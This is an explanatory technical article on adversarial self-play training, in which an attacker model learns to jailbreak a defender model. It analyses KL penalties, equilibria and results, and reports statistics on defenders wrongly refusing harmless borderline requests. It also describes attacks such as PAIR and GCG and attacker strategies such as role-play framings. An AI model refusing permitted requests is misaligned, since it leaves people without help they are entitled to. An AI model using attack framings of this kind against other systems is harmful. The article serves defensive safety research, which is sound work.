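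A trained defender is unlikely to learn to turn back from a harmful answer it has begun. Once it refuses reliably from the first word, it almost never samples the beginning of such an answer, so it gets almost no practice. Lowering β doesn't help, since the tilted policy already recovers. Developers would have to start the defender partway through harmful replies during training, or use a second model to find such replies, as RePULSe does.

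### Supervised data as a second anchor

Liu and colleagues restored most of the lost conversational quality by adding supervised training to the same run. They collected 15,000 harmless requests from WildJailbreak and 15,000 from HelpSteer3, a general dataset. The original assistant answered each one in its usual format, then wrote reasoning that could have led to the answer. A classifier removed harmful answers and wrong refusals, which made up less than 3% of the total. The defender learned to reproduce the remaining examples while continuing to play the game.

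This works as a second KL penalty, with the direction reversed. For one prompt, the average supervised loss over answers from the reference is

− Σ_y π_ref(y) · log π(y) = (entropy of π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The entropy does not depend on the model being trained, so reducing the loss means reducing the forward KL. This direction suits a defender that should keep its old abilities. Unlike the ordinary KL penalty, the supervised loss also covers everyday requests that the game leaves out, and it applies to answers in the assistant's normal format instead of the reasoning format. The equation is only approximate here because the examples were filtered and their reasoning was reconstructed, so they are not exact samples from one reference policy.

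For Qwen2.5-14B, the data raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 20.99 to 38.09, slightly above the original model's. The IFEval score recovered only partly, from 69.1% to 74.3%, compared with 80.4% before training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 17.7 to 21.4, still below the original 24.7, and the extra training added about 50 minutes to a run of 2 hours and 43 minutes.

The data also made the self-play defenders less safe. The table gives attack success on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts for the four models that started with their refusals intact.

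| Model | Self-play | Self-play with data | Defender alone | Defender alone with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% | 53.9% | 68.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.8% | 48.9% | 59.4% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.2% | 37.2% | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 21.4% | 34.5% | 25.9% |

Every self-play defender became easier to attack when trained on the supervised examples, while every defender trained alone became harder to attack, some slightly and others clearly. One possible reason is that self-play had changed the model's response to disguised requests more, so training that pulled it back toward the original assistant had more to undo. Even with the supervised examples, the self-play defenders remained safer on this test than the defenders trained alone.

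The result differs for the fifth model, a Llama model whose developers had removed its refusals. Adding the data to self-play reduced the success rate of attacks on it from 53.6% to 24.0%. A diagram of how the data was made shows the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writing the answers. If the model without refusals received the same data, its supervised examples came from a safer assistant than the KL reference, which could explain the improvement. An anchor preserves its source's behavior, so the choice of source can matter as much as the anchor's weight.

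### Penalising only harmless prompts

A more direct way to avoid the trade-off would be to use one coefficient for harmless prompts and a smaller one, perhaps zero, for attacks. In theory, the defender could then remove all harm from its replies to attacks while staying close to the reference model on harmless prompts. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Bullwinkel and colleagues report trying this.

The supervised data is the nearest available test, since it constrains the defender only on harmless requests. It still raised attack success in self-play. For the 14B model, the share of disguised harmless requests that the defender answered rose from 95.5% to 96.9%, while attack success on disguised harmful requests rose by 10 points. Because the two kinds of request look alike, a model that learns to comply more with one will probably comply more with the other. A separate coefficient would not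 prevent this, though it would remove the direct pull back toward harmful replies.

Dropping the penalty on attacks could also lead the defender to give unreadable replies if the judge checks only for harm, because they would earn the same reward as polite refusals. Even a small coefficient discourages such replies, and the table of residual harm suggests it would hardly reduce safety. A coefficient of 0.1 on attacks and a higher one on harmless prompts might therefore work better than no penalty on attacks, but this would need to be tested.

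### Rewarding useful answers

The defender's reward can also include usefulness. Liu and colleagues reward the defender for not refusing a harmless request, so a curt or clumsy answer earns as much as a good one. Bullwinkel and colleagues have GPT-4.1 rate each answer to a harmless request from 0 to 10 for relevance and for detail, then multiply the two ratings and divide by 100. An answer rated 9 for relevance and 3 for detail earns 0.27, while one rated 9 on both earns 0.81. Half of each defender batch consists of harmless requests, and the two kinds of reward have equal weight.

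The defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained against attackers of two sizes. The first two columns of the table show attack success, and the next two show the share of borderline harmless requests that the defender answered. IFBench is another test of following instructions. The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from AdvGame's own evaluation.

| Defender | WildJailbreak attacks | WildGuardTest attacks | XSTest answered | Harmless WildJailbreak answered | MMLU | IFBench |
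|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.9% | 23.7% | 95.6% | 99.2% | 73.5% | 31.3% |
| Trained against a 7B attacker | 31.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 73.4% | 29.7% |
| Trained against a 14B attacker | 21.2% | 1.7% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 22.0% | 82.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 1.2% | 81.2% | 94.4% | 71.8% | 30.7% |

The defenders that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained became much safer and lost little on the general tests, but they refused more borderline requests that were harmless. The defender trained against the larger attacker refused about 11% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from under 1% before training. The general tests leave out open-ended conversation, where Self-RedTeam's largest loss occurred.

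Evaluations of Self-RedTeam disagree, so the comparison with it needs caution. Liu and colleagues report that their 7B defender answered 96.0% of XSTest's harmless questions, not 82.8%. The table also doesn't show whether the larger KL coefficient preserved the defender's abilities. The two systems also differ in the reward, the reasoning format, how they update the weights, and how they compute and normalise the penalty. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues train only add-on matrices, while Self-RedTeam changes all the weights.

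In their ablation, they removed three parts of the method in turn, each over three random seeds. Attack success rose on average, but MMLU stayed between 73.3% and 73.5% and XSTest compliance between 95.6% and 96.9%. The defender's abilities are therefore probably protected by something they kept constant, such as the coefficient of 0.05, the helpfulness reward or the add-on matrices. They stop training when the attack reward levels off, since further training risks overfitting to the attacker's few strategies. Stopping early also limits how far the defender moves from the reference.

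### Preference training and other kinds of anchor

AdvGame, the system with two separate models from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, replaces the reward and explicit KL penalty with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies in which a judge prefers one to the other. For a safe reply s and a harmful reply u, the standard loss is

−log σ( β · { log [ π(s)/π_ref(s) ] − log [ π(u)/π_ref(u) ] } )

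where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reference appears inside the loss, and β sets how far the model must move to express a given preference. If the judge prefers the safe reply with probability p, the loss is lowest when the difference in curly brackets equals log[p/(1 − p)]/β. At p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, that is 22 nats, so the odds of the harmful reply against the safe one fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

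If the judge always prefers the safe reply, p is 1 and the loss keeps falling however far apart the two probabilities move. Unlike with a KL-penalised reward, no value of β then sets a minimum on the harm that remains. Only the length of training, the learning rate and the rest of the data limit how far the model moves. This may partly explain why AdvGame had the lowest attack success in the table and also answered the fewest XSTest questions, but the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

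Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with two methods that work on a model's internal activations. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful output, did not reduce Qwen2.5-7B's conversational ability (its AlpacaEval win rate was 35.0 before and 35.5 after), but attack success on WildJailbreak stayed at 86.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, they cut attack success from 67.5% to 31.2% without lowering the win rate, so their value depends heavily on the model.

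Latent adversarial training, which nearly eliminated Llama's compliance with harmless requests, did less damage to Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen still had a win rate of 32.2, but it answered only 55.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 94.8%. Self-play without supervised data lowered the same model's win rate to 14.9, but the model still answered 94.8% of those questions. A sweep of the defender's coefficient that used only one of these tests could miss the damage to one of the defenders.

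## When both models are penalised: the equilibrium of the game

When one model trains against a fixed opponent, a KL-penalised run should end at the tilted policy. When both models train, each one's reward depends on what the other has learned, so the natural end point is an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither model could raise its own penalised reward by changing alone. In a small enough game, the equilibrium has an exact formula, in which the defender's penalty coefficient sets how much harm remains and the attacker's sets how often that harm is exposed.

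### The two objectives and their solution

Let ρ(x) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability that the defender answers it with y. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* gives each model a reward and a KL penalty toward its own reference. With a separate coefficient for each model, the objectives are

J_A = Σ_x ρ(x) · { r_A(x) − β_A · log [ ρ(x) / ρ_ref(x) ] }

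J_D = Σ_x ρ(x) · { r_D(x) − β_D · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) }

where r_A(x) and r_D(x) are the two models' rewards for prompt x, averaged over the defender's replies.

Suppose there are finitely many prompts and the defender can choose its replies to each one independently, as if it kept them in a table. The attacker then affects J_D only through ρ(x), which multiplies the expression in curly brackets. A larger ρ(x) makes the prompt count for more in the total, but it does not change which replies are best for that prompt. The defender's optimum is therefore the tilted policy at each prompt, whatever the attacker does:

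π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( R_D(x, y) / β_D )

Against this defender, every prompt earns the attacker a fixed average reward, which we can call r_A*(x). The attacker's problem is now the familiar one of facing a fixed opponent, and its solution is

ρ*(x) ∝ ρ_ref(x) · exp( r_A*(x) / β_A )

The attacker raises the probability of the prompts on which the best penalised defender is still weak. These two policies form the only equilibrium, because each model's penalised objective has a single maximum and the attacker gives some probability to every prompt its reference model can generate, so the defender's responses to all of them affect its objective.

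The argument doesn't require one model's gain to be the other's loss, and AdvGame, the paper's system, doesn't set rewards that way. It rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a disguised harmful request or deflects a disguised harmless one. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker would win whenever it made the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer.

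### A common prompt and a rare one

In this example with invented numbers, the attacker can write two prompts. Its reference model writes the common one 99% of the time and the rare one 1%. The untrained defender gives a harmful reply to the common prompt 10% of the time and to the rare one 99.9%. The attacker's reward is 1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a refusal, and the defender's rewards are the opposite.

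At β_D = 0.5, the trained defender responds harmfully about 0.2% of the time on the common prompt and 95% of the time on the rare one. The attacker uses the rare prompt 6% of the time at β_A = 1 and 99% of the time at β_A = 0.2. The table also includes other values of β_D.

| β_D | Harm on the common prompt | Harm on the rare prompt | Use of the rare prompt at β_A = 1 | Use of the rare prompt at β_A = 0.2 |
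|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 99% | 7% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 95% | 6% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.0005% | 4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | under 1 in a billion | 2 in a million | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The heavily penalised attacker has a measured success rate of 6% against the defender in the second row, while the other attacker has a rate of 94% against the same defender. A developer who saw only the 6% figure might conclude that the defender was nearly safe.

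In the exact solution, a heavy penalty on the attacker only makes the defender's weakness harder to see. In training, it would also slow down fixing that weakness, because the defender learns only from the prompts it receives. Suppose the defender is still untrained and writes eight replies to each of 10,000 prompts. It will refuse the rare prompt about 79 times in total if that prompt makes up 99% of the 10,000, but only about five times if it makes up 6%, which gives training very little to reinforce.

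In the last row of the table, the defender is safe on both prompts, so both earn the attacker the same reward and the penalty returns the attacker to its reference. The final attacker would then be a poor record of the attacks that mattered during training. AdvGame's attacker hadn't fully returned to its reference. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 11.3% against the defender it had trained with.

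One ablation in AdvGame comes close to testing an attacker with a very heavy penalty, because it trains the attacker only to use the right output format, not to write better attacks. The resulting Qwen defender gave harmful replies to 16.6% of adversarial WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 69.6% before any training and 8.5% when the attacker also learned to attack. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the attacker learning to attack, although that learning roughly halved the remaining harmful replies.

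The attacker's reference model also affects which attacks the defender remains weak against. AdvGame uses the KL terms to keep the search within readable text, and suggests perplexity filters for unreadable attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, training cut the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, from 45.0% to 7.2%, but that of GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build mostly unreadable strings, only from 61.6% to 25.3%. GCG has access to the model's weights, so it may be harder to stop for other reasons. But the defender from Self-RedTeam did slightly better than AdvGame's against GCG, at 23.4%, and far worse against PAIR, at 37.2%. AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam is therefore limited to attacks like those its attacker could write.

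### Why training can still cycle

A neural network defender uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to refuse one prompt can change its replies to another. The best compromise across prompts depends on how often each one appears, and therefore on the attacker. If the attacker moves from role-play to fake research requests, the defender may lose some of its resistance to role-play while it adapts, and the attacker can then do better by returning to role-play. If the defender could instead learn its reply to each prompt separately, as in a table, developers could train it to its optimum, then train the attacker, and stop.

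Finite samples have a similar effect. Every prompt has a positive weight in the exact solution, but a prompt with a probability of one in a billion will probably never appear in a run, so nothing corrects the defender's replies to it.

Training in AdvGame can also cycle because the judge is told whether the original request was harmful, while the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Suppose an ambiguous question about locks could come from either kind of request. If the defender answers it, the attacker will start using it for harmful requests, and the defender will learn to refuse. The attacker can then use it for harmless requests to provoke wrongful refusals, until the defender learns to answer again. The defender's best reply depends on which kind of request is behind the question, so the uniqueness argument no longer applies. In Self-RedTeam, the judge classifies the rewritten prompt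 itself, which avoids this problem but relies on the judge to settle ambiguous cases.

Simultaneous updates can turn a conflict of this kind into a growing oscillation. Let a measure how far the attacker leans toward one of two attack styles, and d how far the defender leans toward guarding against that style. The attacker gains when the two have opposite signs, and the defender gains when they match. If each model takes a step of size η in response to the other's current position, with a quadratic penalty of strength β standing in for KL, the updates are

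a_new = a − η · (d + β · a)

d_new = d + η · (a − β · d)

The equilibrium is a = d = 0, and each step multiplies the distance from it by √[ (1 − ηβ)² + η² ]. With η = 0.1 and no penalty, the factor is 1.005, so the pair spirals outward and is 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps. With β = 0.1, the factor is 0.995, and the distance shrinks to about 1/145 of what it was. Real policies cannot spiral outward forever, because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1, but they can swing between extremes. To prevent this, the penalty must be strong enough for the step size, which here means a β above about 0.05.

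### The theorem behind Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues motivate Self-RedTeam with a theorem about the game without KL penalties. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker earns the negative of the defender's reward. They assume a plain refusal earns 0. According to the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe.

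The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt unsafely. An attacker that always wrote this prompt would give the defender a reward of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's reward at equilibrium is also −1. But a defender that refused everything would get at least 0 against any attacker. The original defender could therefore do better by switching to this policy, which contradicts equilibrium.

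The proof assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but a language model samples its replies. For a sampling defender, the same steps guarantee only that the average reward on every prompt is at least 0. Suppose safe answers to some prompt earn 1, harmful answers earn −1, and the defender answers harmfully half the time, so its average reward on that prompt is 0. If the attacker already holds the defender to 0 with another prompt, it gains nothing by switching, and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to a prompt it never receives. Both players are then at equilibrium, with a 50% chance of harm on the unused prompt.

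A KL penalty on the attacker removes equilibria of this kind, because the attacker then at least occasionally writes every prompt its reference model could write. But both steps of the proof also fail under the penalties. In the two-prompt example, an attacker that always wrote the rare prompt would have a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, so at β_A = 1 it would lose 4.6 units of reward to the penalty and gain at most 2. A defender that always refused the rare prompt would diverge by 6.9 nats on that prompt. At β_D = 0.5 it would lose 3.45 units and again gain at most 2, so it does better under its objective by staying 95% harmful there.

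Some harm remains at any positive β_D, because the tilted policy leaves some probability on every reply that the reference can give. But at Self-RedTeam's coefficient of 0.01, the harm would be negligible for almost any prompt. Liu and colleagues take the defender's near-perfect record during training as a sign that it was approaching the safe equilibrium. However, that record covers only the prompts the defender met in training, not every prompt, as the theorem requires.

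#### Penalties as constraints

Self-RedTeam also rewards correct formatting and faithful rewriting, and these terms are not zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat them as constraints on which policies each player may use. Attackers must follow the format and remain able to write harmless prompts, and defenders must follow the format and not refuse harmless requests. Under these constraints, the game is still zero-sum. The training program cannot enforce the constraints exactly, so it subtracts λ times a measure of how far a policy violates them. As λ grows, the penalised game approaches the constrained one.

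Liu and colleagues conclude that the theorem applies unchanged to the constrained game. However, the proof needs a small correction because it relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraint on harmless requests rules out. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers the rest safely would work instead, if the permitted set includes one.

The appendix does not list KL among these terms, and KL would behave differently. Many policies can follow a format perfectly and incur no penalty, but a policy has zero KL divergence only if it matches the reference. Raising both KL coefficients without limit therefore returns both models to their untrained state, in which the defender is harmful 99.9% of the time on the rare prompt.

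With a hard cap of 7 nats on KL for each prompt, and no penalty below it, the defender could choose a completely safe policy, because always refusing the rare prompt takes 6.9 nats. The cap would have to apply to each prompt separately, since a cap on the average would let the defender exceed 7 nats on some prompts and neglect others.

### What the theory of regularised games adds

In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often but do not always choose the best one. In the standard version, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff divided by a constant. This is the tilted policy with a uniform reference. The penalised attacker and defender reach an equilibrium of the same form, except that their references weight the options unequally. The defender's residual harm corresponds to a player's occasional failure to choose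 the best option.

Magnetic mirror descent is a method for reaching such equilibria. Each update raises the expected payoff while penalising movement away from both the current policy and a fixed one, called the magnet. PPO with a KL penalty is similar, since clipping limits each step and the reference policy serves as the magnet. For two-player zero-sum games, magnetic mirror descent provably converges to the penalised equilibrium if its steps are small relative to the weight of the magnet penalty. The oscillation example has the same kind of condition.

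Nash learning from human feedback applies these ideas to language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes it as a game in which two versions of a model compete to write replies that a judge prefers, each with a KL penalty toward the same reference. The Nash learning algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model against a geometric mixture of its latest version and the reference. In an even mixture, each reply's probability is the square root of the product of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. For example, if there are two possible replies, and one has a probability of 99% under the latest version and 50% under the reference, its probability in the mixture is about 91%. The opponent therefore stays closer to the reference than the latest version does.

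When the policy is a table, Nash-MD provably converges in its last iterate, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium, not just the average of the policies produced during training. This matters because developers deploy the final model.

One version of AdvGame runs a game of this kind for each role, which the proof doesn't cover. Each role's game depends on the other role's equilibrium policy, which is unknown during training, so the program uses that role's current policy instead. Sampling from the geometric mixture is also impractical for a large model, so AdvGame replaces the mixture with a moving average of the model's weights. The average starts at the reference, but with a decay rate of 0.95, the reference's share falls below 1% within 90 steps. After that, only the reference term in the loss still pulls the model back toward the reference.

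The moving average still made a large difference. When AdvGame generated prompts and replies with the latest models instead of the averaged ones, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, a much larger increase than fixing the attacker caused. AdvGame suggests that the latest models overfit to recent changes. It also returns the averaged models as its final models, so part of the benefit may come from averaging the defender's weights rather than from giving each model a steadier opponent.

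An anchor therefore seems to dampen oscillation in neural networks too, but the guarantees no longer hold. Shared weights and finite samples are obstacles, as is GRPO's normalisation, which changes the effective coefficients during the run. Training then no longer moves towards the equilibrium for the original coefficients.

GRPO has produced mixed results. AdvGame's GRPO version had erratic rewards and ended at 22.3% on WildJailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that rewards fluctuated at first but converged after about 500 steps. Switching between attacker and defender at every step, instead of every ten, left attack success on WildJailbreak about the same, at 22.9% compared with 21.8%. Starting with an untrained attacker raised it to 32.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points across three runs. The attacker's starting point may therefore matter more than how often training switches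 between the models, though three runs with that much variation are weak evidence.

Rewards can level off even when training has not reached the equilibrium of the full game. If the attacker has settled on a few framings, the defender can learn to resist those while remaining vulnerable to others, and neither model's reward would show this weakness.

### Separate or shared coefficients and references

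The main systems differ in how much the two roles share.

| System | Models | References | β_A | β_D | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One for both roles | The initial checkpoint for both roles | 0.01 | 0.01 | Both roles together |
| AdvGame | Two | One for each model | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both models at each step |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Two | Each model with its add-on weights switched off | 0.1 | 0.05 | Alternating every ten steps |

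The coefficients are not comparable between rows. Within a row, using the same coefficient for both roles links two choices that are separate in the exact solution. In the two-prompt example, a developer might need β_D = 0.5 to protect the defender's other abilities. An attacker with the same coefficient would use the rare prompt 31% of the time, compared with 99% at β_A = 0.2.

The example favours a smaller coefficient for the attacker, while Bullwinkel and colleagues give their attacker the larger one. They may have had good reason, since their attacker also has to stay readable, a requirement the example leaves out. They report no other pairs of values, and neither do the developers of the other two systems, so there is no direct evidence about the best ratio.

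Separate reference models help when the ordinary model refuses to write attacks, as Llama-3.1-8B does. AdvGame uses a copy of that model with its refusals removed as the attacker and keeps the ordinary model as the defender. In its Qwen runs, both roles start from the same model. Self-RedTeam uses a single model for both roles, so that model has to start either with refusals or without them. Self-RedTeam could still measure each role's KL against a different frozen model, though this would take more memory. It could also use a different KL coefficient for each role, since it already computes each role's advantages separately.

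AdvGame argues against sharing weights between the attacker and defender, on the grounds that gradients from one role interfere with the other and that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. "Necessarily" is too strong, because writing a manipulative prompt is a different skill from answering one, and Self-RedTeam's shared models did become safer. But a deployed shared model can still act as the attacker, and a user who reproduced the attacker's instructions might be able to get it to write attacks.

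AdvGame also trains its attacker against a slightly better defender than the current one. The defender writes two replies to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and that reply determines the attacker's result. If each reply is harmful with probability h, both are harmful with probability h². A prompt that works 95% of the time then counts as working about 90% of the time, and one that works half the time counts as working 25% of the time. This steers the attacker toward reliable weaknesses without changing its penalty coefficient.

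ARLAS, a 2025 system that trains models to resist prompt injection, addresses cycling by changing which opponents the models train against. Liu and colleagues describe its method as population-based training, which generally means training against a pool of opponents instead of only the latest one. If a defender learned its response to each prompt separately, as in a table, a pool would change only how often each prompt appeared, not the optimum. A neural network defender can forget older attacks, and a pool makes this less likely by keeping those attacks in training. Models that use tools face a wider range of possible attacks. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends joint training to these models with an attacker that constructs whole tasks to expose unsafe tool use.
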